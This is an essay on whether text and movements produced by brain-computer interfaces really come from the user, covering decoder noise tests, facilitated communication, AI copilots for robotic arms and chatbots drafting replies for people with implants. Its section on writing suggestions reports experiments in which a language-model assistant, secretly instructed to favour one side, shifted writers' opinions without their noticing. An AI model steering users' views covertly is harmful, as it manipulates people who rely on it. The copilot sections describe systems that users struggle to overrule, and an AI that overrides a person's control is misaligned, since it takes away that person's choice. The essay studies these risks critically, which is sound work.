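Teacher forcing, which gives the program the correct preceding words as it writes, nearly tripled the score, but the EEG did not improve it. Without teacher forcing, the program trained and tested on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" when the volunteer was reading a lukewarm film review. It had learned the style of Wikipedia biographies and wrote one whatever the volunteer was reading. Two other language models gave much the same result.

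These results are about particular systems, and EEG might still contain information about language that they failed to use. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a review, lists several other studies that may have the same fault and recommends routine noise tests. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo for any of eight models. They then recorded volunteers reading sentences and silently recalling them, with each sentence repeated 4 or 16 times. On these recordings, the models did better with EEG than with noise. The correlation between what they extracted and a numerical summary of the sentence was 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. That signal is weak and a long way from readable text. Because the sentences were repeated,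 a model could also have done well by recognising one it had met before.

A decoder can pass the noise test and still be nearly useless. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one that produces gibberish when its input is noise, as it should. With real EEG it recovered 2.71% of the nouns, verbs and other content words, compared with 0.04% from noise. An older model that printed the same sentence for every input scored 2.04%, because that sentence contained common words. The new decoder did better when its output was used to pick the right sentence from 24 candidates, succeeding 16% of the time against a chance rate of 4%. It could also tell film reviews from factual texts 84% of the time, which probably accounts for some of that success. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) takes a similar route, decoding a few key words from EEG and letting a language model build the sentence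 around them. It concludes from a comparison with random key words that the EEG drives the gains.

In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) examined an influential method for decoding words from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The method cuts a three-second piece of the recording at the start of each word a volunteer hears, and a network decodes all the pieces of a sentence together. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so they share a stretch of signal, shifted by the time between the starts of the two words. The network can measure the shift, infer how long the first word lasted and rule out words of the wrong length.

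The method identified 22.3% of words from a list of 50 on real MEG, and 22.0% on an artificial signal that contained no brain activity but was cut at the same points. The score fell to 5.8% when the researchers generated separate noise for each word, so that the segments did not overlap. A team that had tested only this second kind of noise would have attributed the gain to brain activity, when almost all of it came from the timing of the cuts.

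Jayalath and Parker Jones then removed the shortcut by decoding each word separately, and combined five recordings of each word with a language model. The word error rate was 36.6%, compared with 73.8% for the language model alone and 74.3% for the brain data alone, so each supplied something the other lacked. The rate was 97.1% when noise replaced the brain data and 88.3% when the brain data was shuffled between words. Part of the success came from the instructions to the language model. The error rate was 55.2% with a generic prompt and 36.6% when the prompt said that the messages came from a patient.

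This is good evidence that the text depended on the brain. But the volunteer was listening to recorded speech rather than trying to communicate, the software had the start time of each word, and the researchers had assembled the test sentences from words recorded at different times.

### Facilitated communication

Long before decoders, a fluent sentence could come from whatever stood between the person and the screen rather than from the person. In the early 1990s, facilitated communication spread through schools and institutions for autistic people and others with little or no speech. A helper, called the facilitator, held or steadied the person's hand as the person typed. People who had never used language began to produce articulate messages, some of which accused relatives of abuse.

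A picture test settled whether messages typed through facilitated communication came from the disabled person or from the facilitator supporting their hand. Each sees a picture that the other can't see, and the two pictures are sometimes the same and sometimes different. If the person sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, you can tell from the typed word which of them it came from. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test of this kind with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators. Nobody typed the name of a picture that only they had seen, and some typed the name of the picture the facilitator had seen. Most facilitators were sincere and were guiding the hand without knowing it, and the results shocked many of them.

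In 2009 newspapers around the world reported that Rom Houben, a paralysed Belgian man whom doctors had thought unconscious for 23 years, was using the technique to type messages with a helper's support. His neurologist, Steven Laureys, then arranged for Houben to see or hear 15 objects and words while the helper was away. When the helper returned, none of the typed answers was correct. The test showed that the messages weren't Houben's, but it did not contradict brain scans that had suggested he was conscious.

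Like the facilitator, a language model supplies likely words whether or not the person has contributed any. The noise test shows what the system produces without the patient, while the picture test keeps the patient but hides the answer from the helper. Both can be applied to the man who spelled with a tone, but the picture test would be more informative for him because nobody doubts that noise would spell nonsense.

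### Whether the user's approval settles the matter

An alternative is to show users the message and ask whether it is theirs. This works fairly well for Harrell, because the speech decoder plays no part in his ratings. But a completely locked-in person would have to approve a message through the same channel that produced it. With a yes/no channel that is right 86.6% of the time, about one wrong message in eight would be approved. If the channel carries no information, approval is not evidence that the message is theirs.

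Even people with a separate channel may accept words they did not choose. In an experiment published in 2014 by Andreas Lind and colleagues at Lund University, volunteers wearing headphones named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. The software had recorded them saying "grey" and "green", which sound alike in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*). On a few trials, it played one recording just as the volunteer said the other word. With the best timing, two thirds of the substitutions went undetected. Volunteers experienced the inserted word as their own in 85% of all undetected cases. If that proportion also held with the best timing, people accepted a wrong word as their own in about 57% of the substitutions made with that timing.

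The experiment made acceptance easy because the two words sounded alike, nothing depended on the answer, and the volunteers had no reason to expect a trick. BCI users know that their decoder makes mistakes and watch for them, as Harrell's ratings show. But a user who can't hear their own voice or move their mouth normally has less to compare with the machine's version, and a synthesiser that imitates their old voice might make a wrong word more convincing.

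Nathan Evans and colleagues tested the feeling of control over a BCI in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015). Healthy volunteers controlled an on-screen image through a BCI, without moving. The researchers altered the image so that it differed from what the decoder had picked up, and asked the volunteers how much in control they felt. Larger alterations usually weakened the feeling. But when a volunteer was controlling the system badly and the alteration corrected the result, the feeling could be strong, and could even grow with the size of the alteration. People judged their control more by whether the screen showed what they had wanted than by whether they had brought it about.

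A language model that repairs a badly decoded sentence could have the same effect, though Evans and colleagues studied simple actions by people without paralysis, and nobody has repeated the experiment with sentences. If the repair restores what the user meant, little harm is done. The risk is greater when the repaired sentence is fluent and close to what the user meant, but not quite right. The user's approval is evidence that they find the message acceptable, but where the message came from and whether it is the user's own are two further questions.

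### Tests that can establish the source

- Tell the user something the operator doesn't know, or show the two of them different things, and see whose information comes out. Someone who knows neither answer should score the result.
- Ask questions with known answers in random order, and fix the number in advance. Then shuffle the "yes" and "no" labels and run the same statistics. They should find nothing.
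- Run the complete system on artificial signals that keep the timing of the real ones, on brain recordings matched to the wrong sentences, and on the language model alone. Never supply the correct previous words.
- Where the user has any other means of answering, compare the two. In *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a patient in intensive care answered the same questions by brain signal and by eye movement.
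- Give outside raters every string the system produced, including those from the bad days, without telling them what the user probably wanted.
- With the user's agreement beforehand, occasionally show a fluent sentence that the decoder did not produce, and count how often they reject it.

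## An AI copilot that guesses the goal of a movement

Software can finish a movement for a BCI user much as a language model finishes a sentence. Most reaches end at a target, such as a cup or an icon, and a program that correctly identifies the user's target can compute most of the remaining path. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles call such a program a copilot. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two copilots, one for a computer cursor and one for a robotic arm, both forms of shared control.

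### The UCLA study

The participants were three people without disabilities and a man known as S2, whose spinal cord injury had paralysed him from the waist down. They wore EEG caps because, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the risks and costs of brain surgery still outweigh the benefits of implants.

S2 steered by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both. A neural network classified the EEG, and a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against the movement already under way, turned the result into a velocity. EEG caps also pick up eye movements, so a decoder can seem to work by tracking where a person looks. To prevent this, the researchers trained the decoder on a task in which an instruction such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions on the screen. After training, the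 network's internal activity did not predict the position better than chance.

The team also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but did not continue with them because their EEG changed too little when they tried to move their legs. Other mental actions might have worked for them. The results for paralysis therefore come from one man whose signal was already usable.

In the cursor test, the screen showed one of eight possible targets, each about 8 cm from the centre. The participant had 24 seconds to reach it and hold the cursor there for half a second. The copilot is a small neural network with a memory, and the team trained it by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. Co-author Sangjoon Lee told Hart (2025), in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that the system infers intent from the surroundings, the task, the history of control and the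 decoder's current output. Since the targets are 45 degrees apart, a heading that is off by 20 degrees still points closest to the right one, so even a poor signal can be enough to identify the goal.

The arm copilot uses a camera and a program that finds objects matching the phrases "small cube" and "cross". The user steers the arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. When the arm comes within 2.54 cm of the centre of a block, it picks up the block automatically, and it puts the block down the same way at a cross. The user can refuse a block only by steering around it.

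In four of S2's seven longer trials, the researchers added a check on his intention. The arm acted only if the block or cross also scored highest on a measure that combined its distance with his direction of movement. Twice the arm did not put a block on a cross he had reached, which delayed him by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it skipped the right block and took a wrong one.

The simplest arm task was to move one block to one cross. The table shows how often each person succeeded.

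| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

According to UCLA Samueli, S2 moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. In single-block trials, he failed more than two thirds of the time even with the copilot. But if each trial called for a particular block and a particular cross, an arm choosing at random would succeed only about once in 16 attempts, so his signal must have contributed.

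S2 did almost four times as well with the copilot on the cursor task. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* applies the same figure to the robotic arm, but no ratio can be calculated for the single-block task because his unaided score was zero. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), points out that the study had one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not resemble daily life. He also thinks the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user", though whether it does depends on how a system combines the user's commands with the copilot's.

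### Blending two commands

UCLA's arm takes over completely at a fixed distance. Many other systems mix the user's command with the copilot's throughout the movement:

output = (1 − b) · user command + b · copilot command

Each command is a velocity, and b is the copilot's share of the blend, from 0 (the user has sole control) to 1 (the copilot does). *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason to blend: earlier studies found that switching control back and forth between user and robot frustrated people and weakened their sense of being in control.

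Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) used the formula at the University of Pittsburgh with two people who had paralysed arms and legs and electrodes implanted in the brain, as reported in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*. The software recognised objects from a library and surrounded each approved grasp with an invisible cone 25 cm long. The value of b was 0 outside the cones and rose inside a cone as the hand moved towards the object. By their equation, the copilot's share is about 1% at the mouth of the cone, 50% at 15 cm from the grasping position, 75% at 12.5 cm and 99.9% at the grasp.

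When several objects are on the table, the software also has to guess which one the user wants. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Pittsburgh system does this with Bayes' rule. All objects start equally likely. The software then compares the hand's path so far with the shortest path to each object, and an object's probability falls exponentially with the detour the user would have made to reach it. If each centimetre of detour counts as one unit in the exponent, an object that implies a 2 cm detour is about 20 times as likely as one that implies 5 cm.

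Finally, the software scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. An object missing from the list has a probability of zero, like a word missing from a speech decoder's dictionary. The listed objects share all the probability, even if the user heads straight for the missing one. Some designers tie b to the software's confidence. *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile robot that hit fewer obstacles with this method. But the software can be highly confident that the user wants the cup rather than the phone even when they want neither.

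### A target that isn't on the list

Suppose a copilot knows eight targets, and the user wants to select a small icon between two of them. The copilot pulls the cursor towards the nearest of the eight targets at 10 cm per second, and the user can push it at up to 10 cm per second in any direction. To select the icon, the user has to hold the cursor on it by cancelling the copilot's pull. The table shows this invented case, with speeds in centimetres per second, and includes a second user whose noisier signal yields only 4 cm per second in the intended direction.

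| Copilot's share b | Copilot's pull | Strongest push back, clear signal | Strongest push back, noisy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 1.6 |

The user with the clear signal can hold the cursor on the icon up to b = 0.5. Above that, the cursor may cross the icon on its way to the listed target but can't stay there. The limit is u / (u + c), where u is the user's top speed and c is the copilot's. For the noisy signal it is 4/14, or about 0.29, so as b rises, the people who most need help are the first to lose the ability to overrule the copilot. Even below the limit, users have to keep pushing against the copilot's pull to stay on the icon.

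At Pittsburgh the copilot has more than half the control once the hand is within about 15 cm of a listed object. The user can regain full control by steering the hand out of the cone, but near the grasp the user's command counts for a thousandth of its normal strength, so the formula alone would make leaving almost impossible. Muelling and colleagues therefore included a rule that raises the user's share when the user's and copilot's commands differ greatly, so that the user can "break away". Downey and colleagues filmed one participant moving away from an object that the system had wrongly identified as his target.

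A rule of this kind has to distinguish a user's disagreement from noise. Zurek and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that reduces its help when none of its known goals fits what the user is doing. They acknowledge that a very noisy operator with an ordinary goal may look like someone with a new one. Many BCI users are noisy operators, especially those with scalp recordings, so a rule sensitive enough to catch their objections would also withdraw help when they need it.

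### What a success rate leaves out

In a test with preset targets, every goal is on the copilot's list, so being unable to reach anything else doesn't lower its score. A copilot could read the user's heading for half a second, move to the target closest to that heading and ignore everything the user does afterwards. If it read the heading correctly 95% of the time, it would score 95%, even though nobody could use it to reach a target that isn't on the list or to change their mind partway through.

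The Pittsburgh team tested whether the user was choosing. They told one participant which of two cubes to lift but did not give the software this information. He lifted the correct cube in 92% of trials with assistance and 46% without, and in 24 assisted trials he lifted the wrong cube once. This is good evidence that he could choose between objects in the software's library, but the test did not include any objects outside it.

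A stricter check is to change the brain signal and keep the scene the same. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with recordings from monkeys and a simulated robot. The system reads the intended direction once, before the movement, and a trained controller then guides the robot using camera images. With three cubes on the table, the robot lifted the intended one in 27 of 30 scenes. When the researchers substituted a signal recorded for another direction, it never lifted the original target. In the 16 scenes where the new direction led to another cube, it lifted that cube 13 times. The signal clearly determined the target, but no user was connected to the robot. The system also holds its first reading until the attempt ends, so a person who changed their mind partway through could not use the brain signal to stop or redirect the robot.

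Three further measures would expose the failures that a success rate hides:

- Free choice of target. The user picks any point, including an empty one, and tells someone who is not operating the system before the trial starts.
- Change of mind. A cue partway through the movement tells the user to go somewhere else, and the researchers count how often they get there.
- Time to overrule. The clock runs from the moment the user begins to resist until the device follows. S2's delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds are accidental measurements of this kind.

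In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) proposes recording how much the copilot assists, how often users override it and how much control they feel they have. Researchers would also replay the same decoded signals with different amounts of help to separate the copilot's contribution from the decoder's. But a low override rate may mean either that the copilot guesses well or that users have learned that resisting it doesn't work.

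### Guessing from the screen and the eyes

A copilot can also infer an intention from what the user is looking at. In *Human intention inference with a large language model can enhance brain-computer interface*, Shiinoki, Iwama and Ushiba had a large language model infer when people meant to select a post on a social network. The model used brain signals, eye movements and the contents of the screen, along with general knowledge about human behaviour and neural activity. Inferring these selections is a much smaller task than acting on requests, as a chatbot does.

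The model was right 79% of the time on average among the 11 of 20 participants whose brain signals responded. This average excludes the other nine, so it covers only the people for whom the method had a chance of working. Shiinoki and colleagues report that the model beat conventional decoders, and that its accuracy depended on combining context, brain signals and background knowledge.

This design needs no fixed list of targets, since any post can be the target. But knowledge of what people usually do is a prior, and it will fit some users badly. For example, someone may stare at a former friend's post without wanting to open it. Gaze and screen content might predict many selections without brain signals, so a useful test would replace the user's brain signals with another person's and measure how far accuracy fell.

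### Whether assistance narrows the user's choices

The strongest evidence for copilots is that people did things they otherwise couldn't. S2 moved no blocks without assistance, and one Pittsburgh participant failed every unassisted trial of the main task but completed 46% with help. The other had once controlled ten dimensions of arm movement, but by 31 months after her operation, her signals had deteriorated and she could control only four. Assistance raised her success rate from 22% to 78%, so it may extend the useful life of an implant.

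The two also found the work easier with help, rating the difficulty at 4.1 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 7.7 and 8.1 without it. Nobody had told them which condition they were in. Nagarajan adds that assistance can reduce fatigue, and that some users may prefer speed to fine control.

However, a copilot makes some actions easy and leaves others as hard as before, or harder. Inside a cone, the Pittsburgh arm ignored the user's commands to open or close the hand until it reached the approved position, so the user could not push a cup aside with a closed fist. Downey and colleagues suggest letting users switch assistance off for such cases. Over months, a household might also start arranging the table to suit what the camera recognises.

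A longer list of possible targets would help. UCLA's vision program can search for other objects if someone types in a new phrase, and *GUIDER* (2026) describes a system that recognises intentions without a fixed set of targets. But more candidates also mean more ways to guess wrong. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that when models that interpret images rank a person's likely goals, the top guess often flips back and forth. Some systems therefore ask the user to confirm before acting, which slows every step. Nagarajan would require confirmation only for uncertain or risky actions and let the software carry out the rest.

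Handing control back is a good answer only if the user can use it. With the copilot off, S2 can still use the cursor, though much less effectively. But he never completed a single-block trial with the arm unaided, so the phrases that someone typed into the vision program largely determine what he can do with it.

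## Chatbots that draft replies for people with implants

UCLA's copilot could pick up only the objects its camera recognised, but a chatbot attached to an implant can write a reply to almost any remark, including replies the user would never have thought of. Since 2024 two implant companies, Synchron and Neuralink, have shown trial participants communicating with the help of general-purpose chatbots.

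Language models do three jobs in these systems. In Harrell's home system, a model chooses among candidate sentences, all guesses at what he tried to say. A chatbot that proposes replies offers sentences the user has not tried to say. An agent acts for the user, for example by opening a website or sending a message.

Word error rate measures how accurately a decoder recovers the words a person intended. It can't measure how well a chatbot drafts replies, because someone who picks a ready-made reply may not have intended any particular words. They may be content with the reply even if they would have said something different without it.

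### Synchron and ChatGPT

Surgeons thread Synchron's implant through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so they don't have to open the skull. Its 16 electrodes pick up a few attempted movements, which software turns into clicks, but they can't pick out words.

In July 2024 Synchron announced that it had added a chatbot from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to this system. Mark, a 64-year-old trial participant with ALS, was using it for messages. The model drafts several replies to the other person's message, and Mark clicks on one or asks for a new set. He told the technology site CNET that the replies had come to sound more like him and sometimes included a swear word, as his own speech does.

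Mark chose from replies that the model had written. If the screen shows four replies, choosing one conveys two bits of information. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 40-word message holds about 200 bits. The question Mark is answering accounts for part of that information, but most of it came from the model.

Offering several replies is better than guessing a single one, as long as they differ in meaning. If all four replies accept an invitation, Mark can't use them to decline. He can ask for a new set, but that request only indicates that the last four were wrong, and if a refusal never appears, he has to spell it out.

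### Brad Smith and Grok

Brad Smith, who has ALS, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant and the first who could not speak. His implant has 1,024 electrodes in the motor cortex and lets him move a cursor. According to Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, signals related to his tongue worked best for steering, and clenching his jaw worked best for clicking. Smith stresses that the device doesn't read words he thinks about. He can leave the cursor in a "parking spot", a feature he developed with Neuralink's engineers, so that it doesn't click on anything while he naps.

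In 2025 Smith used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in two ways. One was an app that listens to a conversation and offers him things to say. Grok 3 writes the options, and a synthetic copy of his old voice speaks the one he picks. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He told MIT Technology Review that it was a creative and funny idea, crediting the chatbot. The friend heard the joke in Smith's voice and would naturally have credited him. Smith did contribute by recognising a good joke among the options.

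He also used Grok to answer questions on the social network X, typing some text with the cursor and asking Grok to turn it into full answers. One reply told a user that he was "typing this straight from my brain". The reply contained several long dashes, which chatbots use heavily, and a reporter asked him about it. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

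The same reply says that he trained for weeks with imagined hand and jaw movements. Fox News reports that hand movements worked badly and that the team moved on to his tongue. Both accounts may be true, since he did start with his hand, but the reply doesn't mention that he steers with his tongue. Readers can't tell whether Smith or Grok left this out.

Smith's standard of responsibility also applies to a minister who reads out a speechwriter's text, and it seems reasonable for public questions and answers. The comparison weakens if the person delivering the text can't easily rewrite it. Smith has to steer a cursor to a sentence he dislikes and type a replacement, while a minister can quickly cross it out. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that using the chatbot involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Tangermann adds that Musk controls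 the implant company, the chatbot and the network where the replies appeared, and asks whether he could influence what Smith says, but offers no evidence that he has.

### Neuralink's phone calls and Grok agent

Unlike Smith's trial, Neuralink's VOICE study decodes words. It began in October 2025, and ClinicalTrialsFinder lists a planned enrolment of six. In September 2026 the company showed its third participant, Terry, speaking in a synthetic version of his own voice. He said he hoped the implant would let him "be a part of the conversation again" (Quintet, 2026, *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*).

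The next month, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of another participant, Kenneth, who was diagnosed with ALS seven years ago. In posts on 29 October, the company called the results prototypes. Until then, Kenneth had to press a button to start and stop decoding. The engineers built a detector that recognises when he is trying to speak. They also connected Neuralink's phone app, Bloom, to iPhone calls, so the synthetic voice goes straight into the call as if from the microphone.

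Harrell's system let Kenneth phone his wife again. The couple had got to know each other through phone calls, and they were soon teasing each other again, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). He also used the app to order a coffee in a café without anyone speaking for him. Nothing in the accounts of the call suggests that a chatbot wrote Kenneth's side of it. He supplied the sentences, and the software chose the wording that best fitted his signals and supplied the voice.

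Küstür (2026) notes in *Neuralink, implantla üretilen sesi iPhone aramalarına taşıdı* that Neuralink gave no error rate for the detector and no figures for the accuracy, delay or long-term reliability of the new features. The detector matters most on the phone, because a falsely detected sentence could go straight to the listener. Neuralink's live display of brain activity complicates detection. Kenneth can try different ways of saying a word in his mind and see which gives the strongest signal. If the strongest is silent and close to ordinary inner speech, the detector will have to distinguish remarks meant for his wife from those he makes to himself.

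The prototype that drew the headlines was a Grok agent. Kenneth says "Hey Neuralink" through the implant, followed by a task, and Grok carries it out on his computer. In the demonstration it took over the screen and opened YouTube. Euronews' headline, *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026), announced that Neuralink had connected the human brain to Grok. Grok receives a decoded request, much as if Kenneth had dictated it, and Antipov (2026) rightly says in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* that the system does not freely read thoughts.

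"Hey Neuralink" resembles Kunz and colleagues' password, but here the software is already decoding, and the phrase determines whether the words go to a person or to the agent. It is much more likely to occur by accident, since people in Kenneth's house must mention the company often. If he told a visitor "you just say hey Neuralink and it opens the film", the agent might open the film.

Decoding errors also do more harm when an agent acts on them. Suppose Kenneth attempts "Hey Neuralink, tell Dr Lowe I can't come on Thursday" and the decoder prints "can" for "can't". In conversation he would see the mistake and correct it, but an agent that sends the message at once would tell the doctor to expect him.

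凤凰网 explains the agent's appeal. Doing a job on a computer with a cursor can take dozens or hundreds of small steps, and the user has to watch all of them, whereas the agent needs only one sentence. But each step also gives the user a chance to stop. Little is lost by skipping the steps when a job is easy to undo, such as opening YouTube, so an agent could handle such jobs alone and ask before it sends, buys or deletes anything.

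| Case | What the user supplied | What the model supplied | The model's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, messages | A click on one of several replies | All the words | Proposing |
| Smith, conversation | A click on one of several replies | All the words and the voice | Proposing |
| Smith, answers on X | Some text and an instruction to expand it | The finished answers | Proposing |
| Kenneth, phone call | The sentences he tried to say | Probably the choice between similar wordings, and the voice | Choosing |
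| Kenneth, Grok agent | A wake phrase and a task | Every step on the computer | Acting |

### How one word becomes a paragraph

Nothing prevents a company from joining these parts together, with a decoder that supplies a word and a chatbot that expands it. In an invented case, a man with a speech implant lives with his daughter. She writes that she is worn out, that the care home they drove past has a lovely garden, and that it has a room free from Monday. Would he mind trying it for a fortnight? The decoder prints one word, "fine". The chatbot, which has read her message, drafts a reply:

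"That's fine, love. I know how tired you've been, and a fortnight would do us both good. The garden looked lovely. Let's start on Monday."

He finds nothing plainly false in the draft and selects it. The synthesiser reads it to her in the voice he had before his illness.

| In the reply | What the daughter infers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| "That's fine" | He agrees | His word |
| "I know how tired you've been" | He has noticed, and doesn't blame her | Her own message |
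| "would do us both good" | He sees some benefit for himself | The chatbot |
| "The garden looked lovely" | He remembers the place and likes it | Her own message |
| "Let's start on Monday" | He has thought about the date | Her own message |

The reply she hears in her father's voice repeats her own hopes. A bare "fine" could have meant that he was willing, resigned or angry, and she would probably have asked which, but the drafted paragraph gives her no reason to ask.

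It can also hide a decoding error. Perhaps he attempted "five", meaning he would go for five days, and the decoder produced "fine". If the reply had been "fine" on its own, he might have spotted the mistake at once, or she might have asked a question that revealed it. Once the chatbot has built four sensible sentences on the wrong word, he has to notice that the whole reply answers a slightly different question. By Harrell's account, his complete decoding failures came mostly in very short utterances, which a chatbot would have most reason to expand.

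At Harrell's pace of about a minute a sentence, correcting all four sentences of the draft would take about four minutes, while accepting them would take a second or two. The most useful control would be a button that sends only the decoded word.

### Whether writing suggestions change opinions

The father in the example approved a reply he would not have written. Experiments with ordinary typists suggest that proposed wording can also change what people think, or at least what they say they think right afterwards.

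Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran the best-known of these studies in 2023. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side. Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, the writers' opinions had also moved towards the assistant's side, though less than their posts had.

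The posts alone would be weak evidence of influence, because people paid to write a post may accept any text that finishes it. The survey is stronger evidence, though participants took it immediately after writing and it covered one topic.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since extended the work to several political questions, including the death penalty and fracking, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not notice the bias in the suggestions or its influence on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so something about writing with the assistant seems to have added to it.

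That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect implant users with a notice that replies may be biased. But the assistants in those experiments had secret instructions to take a side, and neither Synchron nor Neuralink is known to have given a chatbot such instructions. The experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, but they don't measure the slant of the assistants Mark and Smith used.

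A chatbot can also change what people write without anyone intending it. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food or festival, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. When one of them typed "S" for the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan, the model might offer Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Indians had to correct more of what they accepted, so the suggestions sped up their writing less. Kenneth Arnold and colleagues found in 2020 that people with predictive text wrote shorter picture captions, with fewer words the software had not predicted.

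None of these experiments tested people with implants. The typists could ignore a suggestion by continuing to type. At 40 words a minute, a 20-word reply takes them 30 seconds, so accepting a ready-made one in five seconds saves 25. A person who spells with a cursor at eight words a minute needs two and a half minutes for the same reply and would save nearly all of that time. That person has a much stronger reason to accept a suggestion that is only roughly right, and will face the same choice dozens of times a day for years, whereas the experiments lasted a single session.

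Other differences suggest that people with implants may be less easily influenced. Most of what Mark or Smith has to say concerns his own family, friends and plans. He knows far more about these than the model does, and is harder to sway on them than a stranger asked about fracking. And if composing alongside the assistant is part of what changes people's minds, someone who only clicks on a finished reply may be less affected.

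The effect on wording probably carries over to people with implants, and may well be larger because accepting a suggestion saves them much more time. It is uncertain whether their opinions shift in the same way. Someone like Harrell is less exposed than Mark because he can say his own sentences quickly and has little need for suggested ones. Better decoding therefore protects people from unwanted suggestions more than a warning does.

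### What people who use communication aids want

People who can't speak have long used devices that read typed text aloud. Stephanie Valencia and colleagues (2023) gave 12 such people three tools that generate phrases with a language model. One extended a short reply, much like the chatbot in the invented exchange. Another answered questions using background information about the user, and the third turned a few words into a polite request. The participants thought the tools could save them time and effort, both physical and mental. They also wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences.

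Typing can become much faster even when the model only fills in a sentence the user already has in mind. Shanqing Cai and colleagues at Google (2024) built SpeakFaster for people who type with their eyes. The user enters the first letter of each word, and a language model uses those letters and the other person's last remark to suggest complete sentences. In laboratory and field tests, two people with ALS entered text 29% to 60% faster than usual.

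With this method, "I want to leave here" and "I want to live here" both become "iwtlh", so their order in the list depends entirely on the language model. The user can distinguish them by spelling out one word in full, which takes a few extra letters. This is a good form of override because the user spends the effort only on the word that needs it and knows before starting which sentence he is looking for.

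Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who uses a communication aid himself, and colleagues interviewed seven users about humour and then had five try interfaces that suggest witty remarks. The five were willing to give up some control over the wording to make a joke in time, because a joke that comes a minute late isn't funny. In earlier studies, users had been more reluctant to hand decisions to AI. Smith's carrots fit this pattern. He said his app wasn't perfect but kept him in the conversation.

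These studies had few participants, who volunteered to try new tools and so may like them more than most users would. Even so, the findings don't support a single rule such as "never propose sentences the user didn't attempt". Someone who would hate to have a chatbot phrase his condolences might enjoy its puns. Users should be able to turn proposals on for banter and off for everything else, and proposals should be off by default in conversations about money, treatment or where to live.

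### Telling the listener

During the 72-hour session, Neuralink's engineers also tested an optional greeting for phone calls, which tells the listener that the caller is using a communication aid. The greeting explains an unfamiliar voice and perhaps a delay. But it would be true of both Harrell, who attempts his own sentences, and Smith when Grok writes his, so a listener can't learn from it whether the caller chose the words.

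Listeners are unlikely to notice that a chatbot drafted a reply. Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) showed 4,600 people personal profiles, some written by people and some by language models, and the participants did hardly better than chance at telling them apart. A copied voice makes the mistake even easier to make. The case for disclosure is strongest when the listener will act on the exact words, as a doctor, a solicitor or the daughter in the example would. If she had known that her father supplied only one word, she would have asked him about the rest.

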